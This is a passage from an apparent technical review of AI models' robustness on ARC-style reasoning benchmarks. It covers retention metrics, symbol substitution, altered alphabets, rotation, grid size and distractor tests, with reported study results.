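Retention is unreliable when a model solves very few of the original tasks. Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, because they can come from incidental pattern matches. In a set of 120 tasks, 5% is six. A model that solves four originals and two changed versions has a retention of 50%, but it has lost only two tasks.

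When accuracy is near 100%, retention can make a large change look small. A model that falls from 98% to 93% and one that falls from 60% to 57% both retain about 95% of their accuracy, but the first model's error rate rises from 2% to 7%, while the second's rises only from 40% to 43%. Easy tasks can also hide an effect if the change makes them harder but not hard enough for the model to fail. This matters in practice now that the best models score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

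Research on image recognition offers a partial remedy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a classifier that falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses far more. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard classifiers against each other and fitted a trend. Effective robustness is a model's distance from that trend:

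ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new test, and β(acc₁) is the new-test accuracy that the trend predicts. The trend was fitted on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a fall from 98% to 93% counts for more than a fall from 60% to 55%.

ARC experiments usually cover too few models to fit such a trend, and one trend may not suit all solvers. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the relationship breaks down for some kinds of change, and proposes using several original test sets when models were trained on different data. A solver trained on recoloured grids and a general language model differ in this way. Without a trend, the safest comparison is between models with similar accuracy on the unchanged tasks.

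Taori and colleagues also check whether accuracy on the new test has improved, since a method can raise retention by making a model worse on the originals. Suppose extra training takes a solver from 60% on unchanged tasks and 48% on changed ones to 50% and 45%. Its retention rises from 80% to 90%, although it now solves fewer tasks in both sets. They found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading alterations. On a test that scored each classifier on its worst result among neighbouring, unedited video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points above the trend, but those based on the ResNet50 network were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet50. A retention figure should therefore always appear with both accuracies.

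### Two attempts and voting

Allowing extra attempts can hide failures caused by changing a puzzle. Suppose a model solves a task in 90% of attempts, but in only 70% after the colours are changed. With two independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 99% before the change and 91% after it. Retention rises from 78% with one attempt to 92% with two, although the model is no more reliable.

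One of Qwen3.8-27B's two attempts at the ARC-AGI-2 inputs was right on 59 and the other on 64, but at least one was right on 84. Two-attempt scoring gives full credit for all 84, including the 45 that the model solved only once. Beger and colleagues count a single attempt, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with ARC Prize's two-attempt scores.

Voting has a similar effect, and a score's name may not show it. "Pass@1" usually means that a model has one attempt, but *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) explains that the Pass@1 figure reported for one small solver refers to the winner of a majority vote over many outputs. If a solver produces those outputs from randomly recoloured copies of the puzzle, recolouring the puzzle beforehand barely changes the vote, because the copies still come from the same pool. Retention will be close to 100% even if individual predictions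 depend heavily on colour. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the predictions before the vote.

### Why retention figures from different test sets cannot be ranked

A retention of 90% in one study and 80% in another does not show that the first model is more robust, because the second study may have used harder tasks, more drastic changes or fewer attempts. Even without any changes to the puzzles, a model's scores on two sets can differ enough to look like a robustness effect. The program-writing solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* scored 76.11% on the public tasks and 72.90% on the semi-private ones in early 2026. Dividing the second score by the first gives 95.8%, but this ratio does not measure the effect of changing colour or orientation, because the two sets contain different puzzles. The problem is greater for ARC-AGI-1, because Chollet and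 colleagues report that its public evaluation set has generally been easier than its private one.

Scoring rules differ even when the puzzles are the same. *CodeIt* (2024) describes two ways of using the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. One counts 400 tasks, allows three candidate solutions and requires every test output of a task to be right. The other splits the tasks into 412 items with one test input each and allows a single solution. If a solver fails one of a task's two test inputs after a recolouring, it loses the whole task under the first rule but only one of two items under the second.

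Models can be ranked by retention only if they attempted the same original tasks and the same changed versions, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. Each model also needs to repeat the unchanged tasks, because flip rates can differ between models. In the 48 ConceptARC cases, Claude Sonnet 4's flip rate was more than twice o3's.

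## Tests that change the colours or the symbols

Replacing each digit of an encoding with another character leaves every shape and position in the grid unchanged. In a 2026 test that replaced digits with punctuation marks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost more than a sixth of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. The cause is uncertain because this replacement changed several things at once. Permuting the digits among themselves would rule out some possible causes, but nobody appears to have published that test for a general language model from 2025 or 2026.

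### GPT-5.2 on grids of punctuation marks

Beger and colleagues ran the test after they noticed that models often stated rules that treated the colour codes as numbers. They describe it in an appendix to the 2026 revision of their ConceptARC study. They took the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and made the same ten replacements in every grid:

```
digit    0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
symbol   ! ? & @ # % $ ^ ~ /
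```

With these symbols, the test input of the "keep the larger object" task from the first section looks like this:

```
! ! / / !
! ! / ! !
# ! / ! !
! ! ! ! !
```

GPT-5.2 attempted both sets twice with digits and twice with symbols, at medium reasoning effort. The table also includes aggregate retention and the gap as a number of tasks, both calculated from the published scores.

| Public evaluation set | Pass | Digits | Symbols | Retention | Gap in tasks |
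|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (400 tasks) | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 82% | 56 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (400 tasks) | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% | 83% | 55 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120 tasks) | 1 | 22.5% | 16.81% | 75% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120 tasks) | 2 | 23.47% | 13.47% | 57% | 12 |

On ARC-AGI-1, the loss is much larger than the variation between repeat runs. The two digit runs differ by 3.6 percentage points and the two symbol runs by 3.9, but the worse digit run scores 10 points higher than the better symbol run. The runs are numbered arbitrarily, so either digit run can be compared with either symbol run, and retention across these pairings ranges from 78% to 87%.

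The ARC-AGI-2 evidence is much weaker. Retention was 75% in the first pass and 57% in the second, but these figures come from gaps of only about 7 and 12 tasks. The appendix gives only totals, so a paired analysis is impossible. The unpaired 95% interval for the first pass runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 16, and the interval for the second pass barely excludes zero. Both passes show a loss, as on ARC-AGI-1, so some loss is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

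The experiment tested only GPT-5.2 at medium effort with one set of symbols, and Beger and colleagues call it preliminary. GPT-5.2 at medium effort was not the strongest system of its time. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0%. The leading models of December 2026 score higher, and they seem to have no published symbol-substitution results.

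GPT-5.2 still solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when they were written in punctuation instead of digits, so reliance on the usual encoding can explain only part of its performance.

### Possible causes of the loss

Beger and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the numerical encoding because they trained on ARC tasks written that way. The models might have memorised particular tasks, since both evaluation sets are public, and a high score would then be misleading about new puzzles. They might instead have trained more on grids of digits than on grids of punctuation, which would not make the score misleading about new puzzles that also use digits.

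GPT-5.2 retained more of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks have been public since 2019, than on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025. If memory of particular tasks were the main cause of the loss, the drop should have been larger on the older set. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because ARC-AGI-2's tasks are harder and its scores are noisy.

The model may also have used the order of the digits. A shortcut such as "keep the highest digit" has no obvious equivalent for punctuation marks, so a model that relied on it would have to find another rule. Beger and colleagues say such shortcuts may have contributed to the drop, but the appendix does not show how many of the lost tasks GPT-5.2 had solved this way.

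The loss could also come from tokenisation, which splits text into tokens, the characters, parts of words or whole words that a language model processes. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, found that many models had scored near zero on an earlier version of ARC because its grids had no spaces between cells. A tokeniser could turn "8686" into two copies of the token "86", which hides the alternation of 8 and 6. Franzen and colleagues changed their solver's tokenisation to prevent such merges.

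Punctuation can cause the same problem, because many tokenisers have single tokens for common runs such as "//" or "##". Spaces or commas between the cells would prevent most of these merges. Some of the marks also have other uses that a model has often seen in training, such as # to start a comment in code or $ to enclose a formula.

Even without new symbols, the format of a grid affects how accurately a model reads it. In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe grids from five ARC-AGI-2 tasks, each in four text formats and five image formats. In one grid with five isolated coloured cells, the model located all five when spaces separated the digits, but placed one a column too far to the right when each row was a single unbroken string. An error like this is enough to fail a task under exact-match scoring.

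Finally, a puzzle might be harder simply because its characters are unfamiliar. Mirchandani and colleagues tested this on ARC in 2023 by replacing the digits with tokens chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. In one alphabet, 8 became "falls" and 9 became "Chev". OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, solved 85 of 800 tasks with digits and an average of 44 with five random alphabets, or 52% as many.

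They also tried random tokens on puzzles that a program had generated for the study, in which the model had to reverse, swap or repeat the items of a sequence. Accuracy fell from 75% to 58%. The model could not have remembered these puzzles, so the unfamiliar tokens must have caused at least some of the difficulty. It is unknown whether they would also lower the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a far stronger model.

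Mirchandani and colleagues emphasised that the model could still solve dozens of ARC tasks written in arbitrary tokens, which suggested some general ability to handle patterns. Beger and colleagues emphasised that GPT-5.2 lost accuracy. The two readings are compatible, because a model can have a general ability and still perform better in a familiar encoding.

### The missing control: permuted digits

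A colour permutation would help to separate these explanations, because the changed grids would still consist of ordinary digits. The tokeniser would treat them as before, provided that the cells are separated, and the model would have no new characters to interpret. The explanations therefore predict different results:

| Possible cause of the loss with punctuation | Expected accuracy with permuted digits |
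|---|---|
| The model remembers public tasks in their usual colours | Falls |
| The model uses coincidences in the order of the digits | Falls, unless the new order happens to help as well |
| The model has had more practice with grids of digits | Stays about the same |
| The tokeniser splits punctuation irregularly | Stays about the same |
| Unfamiliar characters make any grid harder to read | Stays about the same |

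GPT-5.2 averaged 79% on ARC-AGI-1 with digits and 65% with symbols. If it also scored about 79% with permuted digits, neither remembered grids nor numerical coincidences could explain much of the drop. If it scored about 65%, the punctuation itself probably caused little of the drop. A score in between would suggest that the punctuation and at least one of the other two causes contributed.

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. They trained small language models on puzzles from generators that can vary colour, position, object arrangement and grid size separately, but grid size was the only property they varied on its own. They describe varying the others as possible extensions.

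A permutation test would also need to compare a version that permutes all ten digits with one that keeps 0 fixed. If accuracy falls only in the first version, the model probably depends on 0 meaning "empty". Other colours can have customary roles too. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a grey axis and a black corridor. Permuting the colours throughout such a puzzle leaves it solvable, but a solver that has learned to expect a grey axis loses a useful hint. Lower accuracy with permuted digits could therefore reflect habits learned across many tasks instead of memory of one task.

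Stable accuracy would not be conclusive either, because a model that had trained on recoloured copies of public tasks could recognise them in any colours. The experimenter would have to use new tasks to rule this out. Replacing digits with letters would be another useful comparison, since letters are more familiar than rows of punctuation and have a different conventional order from digits.

### Symbols in number matrices

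Researchers had a similar dispute about earlier models, and that time they also tested people on the changed problems. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded university students on several kinds of analogy problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then changed these problems in ways meant to preserve the reasoning they required.

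One kind of problem was the digit matrix, a 3×3 arrangement with one missing entry:

```
[2] [5] [6]
[5] [6] [2]
[6] [2] [ ]
```

Each row and column contains 2, 5 and 6, so the answer is 5. Lewis and Mitchell made one set of variants by replacing the digits with other symbols, and another by moving the blank to a random position. They gave the problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 301 people recruited online, each of whom solved ten. The table shows average accuracy:

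| | Original digits | Symbols | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

The models' robustness depended on the type of surface change. Both retained 97% to 98% of their accuracy with symbols but only 59% when the blank moved. In a separate check, GPT-4 had correctly named the position of the blank in all nine cases, so it could evidently find the blank, at least in a simple matrix.

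The symbol result suggests that unfamiliar characters need not lower scores much, although a matrix has only nine entries while an ARC grid can have 900 cells. Some of the original matrices use progressions, such as 2, 3, 4, which are the problems most likely to reveal a reliance on numbers. Lewis and Mitchell excluded these from the symbol version because symbols have no inherent order. The average for the original digits includes them, so the two columns do not cover the same mix of problems.

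### Letter strings in altered alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell found a much larger effect with letter strings. In a typical problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e" and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The researchers created fictional alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by using non-letter symbols in a set order, and showed the new alphabet with each problem.

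They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against 263 people, who each attempted 14 problems. On the simplest problems, human accuracy stayed roughly constant across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, especially with symbols. Averaged over the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of these problems, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. But on problems that required one further generalisation, such as applying the change to a longer string, people's accuracy also dropped substantially when symbols replaced the letters.

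These altered alphabets differ from a colour permutation because a rule such as "replace the last letter with its successor" depends on the order of the alphabet, whereas the rules of an ARC task do not depend on the numerical order of the colour codes. A solver of the altered problem must look up positions in an unfamiliar list as well as find the analogy, so it can fail at either step.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu made this objection in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), a reply to an earlier version of the letter-string study and to a similar critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They argued that the models had trouble with counting positions in a list, not with reasoning by analogy. To test this, they used an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t" and let GPT-4 write and run code. In one problem, the last letter of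 a string moved two places along the alphabet, so "k w b f" had to become "k w b t". GPT-4 wrote code to find the letters' positions without being told to.

GPT-4 performed about as well as the people in the study when it could use code, and significantly worse when it couldn't. Its published error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one place and 30 of 60 with a step of two. The researchers also created a second scrambled alphabet to test whether GPT-4 had memorised the problems. Its accuracy was nearly the same, so it probably had not.

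However, the comparison does not isolate counting. GPT-4 without code had to give only its answer, while the version with code could work through each problem step by step, which may have helped on its own. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a fictional alphabet. The models could therefore probably use the new order to some extent, although finding one neighbour is easier than tracking several letters through an analogy.

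Webb and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers, some of which came from problems with more than one defensible answer. Suppose "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w". The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the fictional alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. The two rules give different answers for "h r q a j". Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had reported for people.

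### Newer models on the scrambled alphabet

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet problems from this reply to five recent models. Each model attempted 600 problems with a step of one place and 600 with a step of two:

| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
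| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

The people in the earlier study averaged 51.5% with a step of two, and four of the five models scored higher. With a step of one, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at low reasoning effort, about ten points less than at high effort. GPT-5.2's loss on ARC might also have been smaller at a higher setting, but Beger and colleagues tested only medium effort.

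GPT-5.4's scores show that a scrambled alphabet is no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest models. A retention figure cannot be calculated from them, because Long and colleagues did not test the same models with the ordinary alphabet. All the problems also use the same scrambled alphabet, and newer models may have seen them in training, because Webb and colleagues had put their problem sets online by 2024. A fresh alphabet, like the one Webb and colleagues created for GPT-4, would address both weaknesses.

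The weaker models' scores also call for some caution. With a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the problems that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and GLM-5.3 solved 7%. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 with code failed all ten problems of this type, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer as correct, so their figures do not show whether a model misread the alphabet or found a different rule.

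## Tests that change orientation or grid size

A quarter turn keeps every colour and shape in a puzzle but changes the order in which a language model reads the cells. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, found that GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 puzzles with horizontal objects but only one of 50 when the objects were vertical. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on ARC tasks for a general language model from 2025 or 2026. On grid size, Nishat and colleagues reported in October 2026 that three small models lost between 65% and 91% of their accuracy on grids larger than those in their training data.

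### How a quarter turn changes the text

A horizontal line on a 4×4 grid becomes vertical when the grid turns clockwise:

```
Original      Quarter turn clockwise
0 0 0 0       0 0 5 0
5 5 5 5       0 0 5 0
0 0 0 0       0 0 5 0
0 0 0 0       0 0 5 0
```

A language model reads each grid as a single sequence, here with bars for the line breaks:

```
Original      0 0 0 0 | 5 5 5 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0
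Turned        0 0 5 0 | 0 0 5 0 | 0 0 5 0 | 0 0 5 0
```

In the original, the 5s form an unbroken run from cell 5 to cell 8 of the sequence. After the rotation they are cells 3, 7, 11 and 15, and the model has to work out that they share a column. Widening a grid also moves vertical neighbours further apart in the text, which makes columns harder to follow even without rotation.

Of the eight dihedral transformations, only the two quarter turns and the two diagonal reflections turn rows into columns. A half turn reverses the reading order but keeps horizontal neighbours next to each other. If a model makes errors because the cells of a column are scattered through its input, a quarter turn should lower its score on puzzles with horizontal lines much more than a half turn would.

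A test with tables supports this mechanism. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models to find a row by one of its values and return another value from the same row. They wrote out each 256-cell table both row by row and column by column. With 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher for the row-by-row text. With 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35 to 59 points higher for the column-by-column text.

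The wrong answers fit the same explanation. When one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, read the widest tables row by row, its answer came from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4%. But writing the tables column by column helped only when each column's name appeared next to its values. ARC grids have no column names, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

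Orientation can also matter because a language model writes its answer from left to right. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, tested this with puzzles whose output contains the input grid and its mirror image side by side. If the mirror image goes on the right, the row "1 2 3" becomes "1 2 3 3 2 1", and the model can copy the row before reversing it. If it goes on the left, the row becomes "3 2 1 1 2 3", and the model has to write the reversed half first. GPT-4o solved 28 of 100 puzzles with the mirror image on the right and 13 of 100 with it on the left.

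Reflecting a whole puzzle of the first type produces one of the second type, so an equivariant solver should do equally well on both. Both versions keep each row together, so columns cannot explain the difference. Models that reason at length before answering may be less affected, because they can work out the reversed half before writing the grid.

### Rotated puzzles

Xu and colleagues used three types of puzzle, called Fill, Move and Pile, with 50 horizontal and 50 vertical puzzles of each type. They gave GPT-4 the grids as text, and then as lists of objects and their attributes, which they extracted with an older ARC solver called ARGA. The table shows how many puzzles GPT-4 solved out of 50:

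| Puzzle type | Grid as text, horizontal | Grid as text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

GPT-4's retention, its vertical score divided by its horizontal score, was 0% to 2% with text grids and 88% to 102% with object lists. GPT-4 could evidently apply these rules in both directions once it was given the objects' positions. Xu and colleagues conclude that its difficulty was in recognising objects whose cells were scattered through the text.

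However, the object lists may have provided more than locations. ARGA can divide a grid into objects in several ways, and the researchers used the division it selected as best for solving each task, which could have hinted at which features mattered. Scores on the horizontal puzzles also rose. The comparison covers only three types of rule.

Rotating a whole benchmark by 90 degrees would give results that are harder to interpret, because horizontal objects become vertical and vice versa. A model that processes rows better than columns would fail some tasks it had solved and solve others it had failed. These changes could cancel out in aggregate retention, so a rotation test should also report paired retention and the flip rate.

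Other researchers have used rotation to help models. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes giving language models each task in its original form, transposed (with rows and columns exchanged) and rotated by 90 degrees. GPT-4 solved 59 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks with one attempt at the original, and 85 with three attempts across orientations. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the number solved rose from 15 to 32.

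Two of the researchers behind that work, with Kiril Bikov, developed the idea into AugARC (2024), a benchmark that adds rotated versions of existing tasks. *MASR*, which describes a solver that combines language models with program search, reports that language models consistently score higher on AugARC than on ordinary ARC.

These gains do not show how much orientation matters, because the models also had more attempts. Extra attempts raise scores even without rotation, as they did for Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2. There was no control in which the models had three attempts at the original orientation.

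Scores on unchanged tasks provide some indirect evidence about how well the best current models handle different orientations and grid sizes. ARC tasks include vertical lines and grids of up to 30×30 cells. GPT-6.2 could not have scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 if it failed nearly all puzzles with vertical objects, as GPT-4 did. It could still have a smaller weakness, or do worse on a familiar task in an unfamiliar orientation.

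The closest recent test, *TsuGO* (2026), uses problems from the board game Go. It reports that models' results were consistent with those on the original board for 60.0% of problems after a half turn, 64.4% after a horizontal reflection and 77.8% after the stone colours and the player to move were swapped. Noise between repeat runs may explain some of the inconsistency, but noise alone would not explain why rotation reduced consistency more than the colour swap did. Scattered columns do not explain it either, since a half turn keeps rows intact. The models may have relied on familiar board layouts or coordinates.

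Comparable results for people on rotated ARC tasks also appear to be missing, as *H-ARC* measured accuracy on the original tasks only.

### Larger and smaller grids

Nishat and colleagues tested the effect of grid size by training models on one range of sizes and testing them on another. They used 123 task generators from the ARC-TGI collection, each of which can produce many puzzles with the same rule. Small grids were at most 15×15, and large grids started at about 16×16. Each model trained on 50 puzzles per generator. The test set for each size range had 2,360 new puzzles, 20 from each of 118 generators.

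The three models had different designs. Qwen3-1.7B is a decoder-only model, which processes the puzzle and its own answer as one sequence from left to right. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. T5Gemma is an encoder-decoder model, which processes the whole puzzle in both directions before it starts to write. The table shows exact-match accuracy, with retention calculated as accuracy on the unfamiliar size divided by accuracy on the familiar one:

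| Model | Training grids | Small test grids | Large test grids | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Small | 68.5% | 24.3% | 35% |
| Decoder-only | Large | 51.4% | 65% | 79% |
| Mixture-of-experts | Small | 53.1% | 12.7% | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts | Large | 36.4% | 42.4% | 86% |
| Encoder-decoder | Small | 64.4% | 5.9% | 9% |
| Encoder-decoder | Large | 45% | 33.9% | 133% |

In the last row, the encoder-decoder model scored higher on the unfamiliar size because small grids are much easier for it. Training on large grids still made it worse at small ones, since it had scored 64.4% on them after training on small grids.

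Comparing models on the same test grids removes this difference in difficulty. On large grids, models trained on small grids solved 37%, 30% and 17% as many puzzles as those trained on large grids, in the order of the table. On small grids, models trained on large grids solved 75%, 69% and 70% as many as those trained on small grids. All three models therefore did worse on an unfamiliar size, and the loss was greater when moving from small grids to large ones.

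The generators produced new puzzles for each test, so these figures do not compare the same puzzle at two sizes. Larger grids also have room for more or bigger objects. Nishat and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 or more.

### From familiar rules to ARC-AGI

The same models did far worse on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. The decoder-only model scored 54.4% on new puzzles from generators it had trained on, but at most 3.5% (14 out of 400) on the ARC-AGI tasks. The mixture-of-experts model fell from 32.8% to 2.75% and the encoder-decoder model from 21.1% to 2.0%.

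Nishat and colleagues caution that ARC-AGI differs in both difficulty and rules, so the fall in scores does not measure the effect of new rules alone. People also find these tasks harder, but participants in *H-ARC* scored an average of only 12 points lower on them than on the training tasks. Tasks that are moderately harder for people may still be far harder for a small model.

The scores before and after the drop are both somewhat inflated. The researchers used the familiar puzzles to choose the best of 624 training configurations, and the ARC-AGI figures are each model's best result from several points in training. Across those points, the decoder-only model's score varied between 0.25% and 3.5% with no steady trend, so more training on familiar rules did not reliably help with new ones.

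The averages also hide large differences between rules. Of 191 generators, the decoder-only model scored above 80% on about 50, the mixture-of-experts model on about 25 and the encoder-decoder model on about 10. Scores on many others stayed near zero, so the models had little skill on those rules that could transfer.

When the number of generators used for training rose from 60 to 193, accuracy on a fixed set of 50 rules increased from 39.3% to 51.6% for the decoder-only model, from 39.1% to 45.0% for the mixture-of-experts model and from 7.5% to 13.0% for the encoder-decoder model. These gains came from only some of the rules. Many difficult rules remained unsolved even when the number of examples per rule increased from 10 to 100.

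### A missing rule or a limit of length and layout

The decoder-only model can process large grids, since it scored 65% on them after suitable training. Its score of 24.3% after training on small grids must therefore depend on what it learned from those grids. It may have learned patterns that work only on small grids, or it may have learned a general rule but locate cells in a way that fails when rows are longer than 15 cells.

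Models can fail on larger grids even when they have no rule to infer. In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM-4-9B to transpose matrices written as text. After training on three sizes, it was right on 88.6% of 12×12 matrices, 57.4% at 16×16, 4.1% at 18×18 and none at 20×20. Even a version trained only on 20×20 matrices scored just 0.8% at that size, while a related model that received the matrices as images scored 90.8%.

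*Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reports a similar decline for models without special training. When asked to reflect grids, Anthropic's Claude with a medium amount of reasoning succeeded on 70% of trials at the five smallest sizes and on none at the five largest. The sizes ranged from 2×2 to 200×200, and the largest were far bigger than any grid in ARC.

Exact-match scoring adds to the effect of grid size because a single wrong cell fails the whole grid. If a model gets each cell right with an independent probability of 99.9%, it completes a 10×10 grid without error 90% of the time but a 30×30 grid only 41% of the time. This probably mattered little for the decoder-only model in the Nishat study, whose accuracy was only 3.5 points lower on large grids than on small ones when it had trained on the size being tested.

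Changing the form of the question or the answer also helps separate the explanations. When Nishat and colleagues trained the models to write a program for the rule instead of the output grid, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 52.3% for the decoder-only model, from 33.7% to 59.0% for the mixture-of-experts model and from 0% to 16.1% for the encoder-decoder model. A program need not get longer as the grid grows, so some of the earlier failures probably came from having to write out the grid. But learning to write programs may also have helped the models find rules, because a programming language favours certain kinds of solution.

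Going from one demonstration to four raised accuracy from 36.7% to 51.9% for the decoder-only model and from 20.1% to 30.6% for the mixture-of-experts model, but lowered it from 43.6% to 23.4% for the encoder-decoder model. Extra demonstrations provide more evidence about the rule, so this decline suggests that the encoder-decoder model has trouble with longer inputs. It can take in about 8,000 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the decoder-only model. A puzzle with three demonstrations on 30×30 grids has 6,300 cells, not counting the answer.

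Layout cannot explain every failure, though. In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly transposed 91% of the test grids from 100 puzzles about moving an object, so it could apparently read most of the grids well enough to rearrange them, yet it solved only 13 of the puzzles. When the researchers described the same puzzles in words with coordinates, GPT-4o solved 53, so the change in description helped it find or apply the rule more often.

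Nishat and colleagues also measured how narrowly each model's attention (its weighting of different parts of the input) focused on the test grid. They used one small and one large puzzle that all three models solved after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones. The encoder-decoder model's attention was much more concentrated after training on large grids. The decoder-only model's attention hardly differed, although only training on large grids led to correct answers. The researchers treat these results as exploratory, and two puzzles are too few to identify a cause.

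They conclude that their study "does not establish the absence of abstract reasoning", because exact-match scores cannot show how a model arrived at an answer. The wrong answers may be more informative, as they were in the table experiment by Ma and colleagues. Exact match counts every wrong grid as a failure, but a grid with the right line one column out of place suggests that the model lost track of the cells, while a line in the wrong direction suggests that it had the wrong rule.

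## Tests that add irrelevant elements

Few researchers have added distractors to ARC-style grids, and nobody appears to have published a retention figure for ARC tasks with added objects. The best-controlled evidence comes from arithmetic word problems. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found that adding a neutral clause without numbers lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B by about one percentage point, while adding an equally long clause that seemed relevant lowered it by 17 points.

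### Kinds of distractor

Distractors differ in what they could lead a solver to do wrong. The examples in this table are for the rule "recolour the largest object":

| Kind of distractor | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stray cells | Single cells scattered over the background | The solver treats a speck as part of a nearby object |
| Objects of an irrelevant kind | A grey line along one edge | The solver recolours every object |
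| Extra attributes | Some objects have a hole, at random | The solver looks for a meaning in the holes |
| Objects that share a feature with the relevant one | A small object in the same colour as the largest | The solver chooses by colour instead of size |

Objects that resemble the relevant one are probably the hardest to ignore. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that, in tests with text documents, reasoning models became less accurate and reasoned for longer as the distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the models apparently used the extra reasoning on material that looked relevant.

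### A shortcut that fails when an object is added

In this made-up task, 1 is blue, 2 is red, 4 is yellow and 5 is grey:

```
Demonstration 1
input           output
1 1 0 0 0 0     2 2 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 4 0     2 2 0 0 4 0
0 0 0 0 4 0     0 0 0 0 4 0

Demonstration 2
input           output
0 5 0 0 0 0     0 5 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1     0 0 0 2 2 2
0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0

Test input      correct output
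0 0 0 0 1 1     0 0 0 0 2 2
4 0 0 0 1 1     4 0 0 0 2 2
4 0 0 0 0 0     4 0 0 0 0 0
```

The intended rule is "recolour the largest object red". The largest object is also the only blue one in every grid, so "recolour the only blue object" gives the same three outputs. The two rules come apart when the test input gains a single blue cell:

```
With distractor   largest object    everything blue
0 0 0 0 1 1       0 0 0 0 2 2       0 0 0 0 2 2
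4 0 0 0 1 1       4 0 0 0 2 2       4 0 0 0 2 2
4 0 1 0 0 0       4 0 1 0 0 0       4 0 2 0 0 0
```

The intended rule still changes only the block, but the shortcut no longer identifies a single object, so a solver that relied on it might well recolour both.

However, "recolour everything that is blue" also fits the two demonstrations, so the answer on the right is not yet an error. A third demonstration, in which a small blue object stays blue, would rule out that reading. ("Recolour the largest blue object" would still fit, but it gives the correct answer here.) Both versions of the task should include this demonstration, so that they differ only in the test input. A solver that recolours everything blue would then pass the version without the distractor and fail the other, and the rule behind its wrong answer would contradict the third demonstration.

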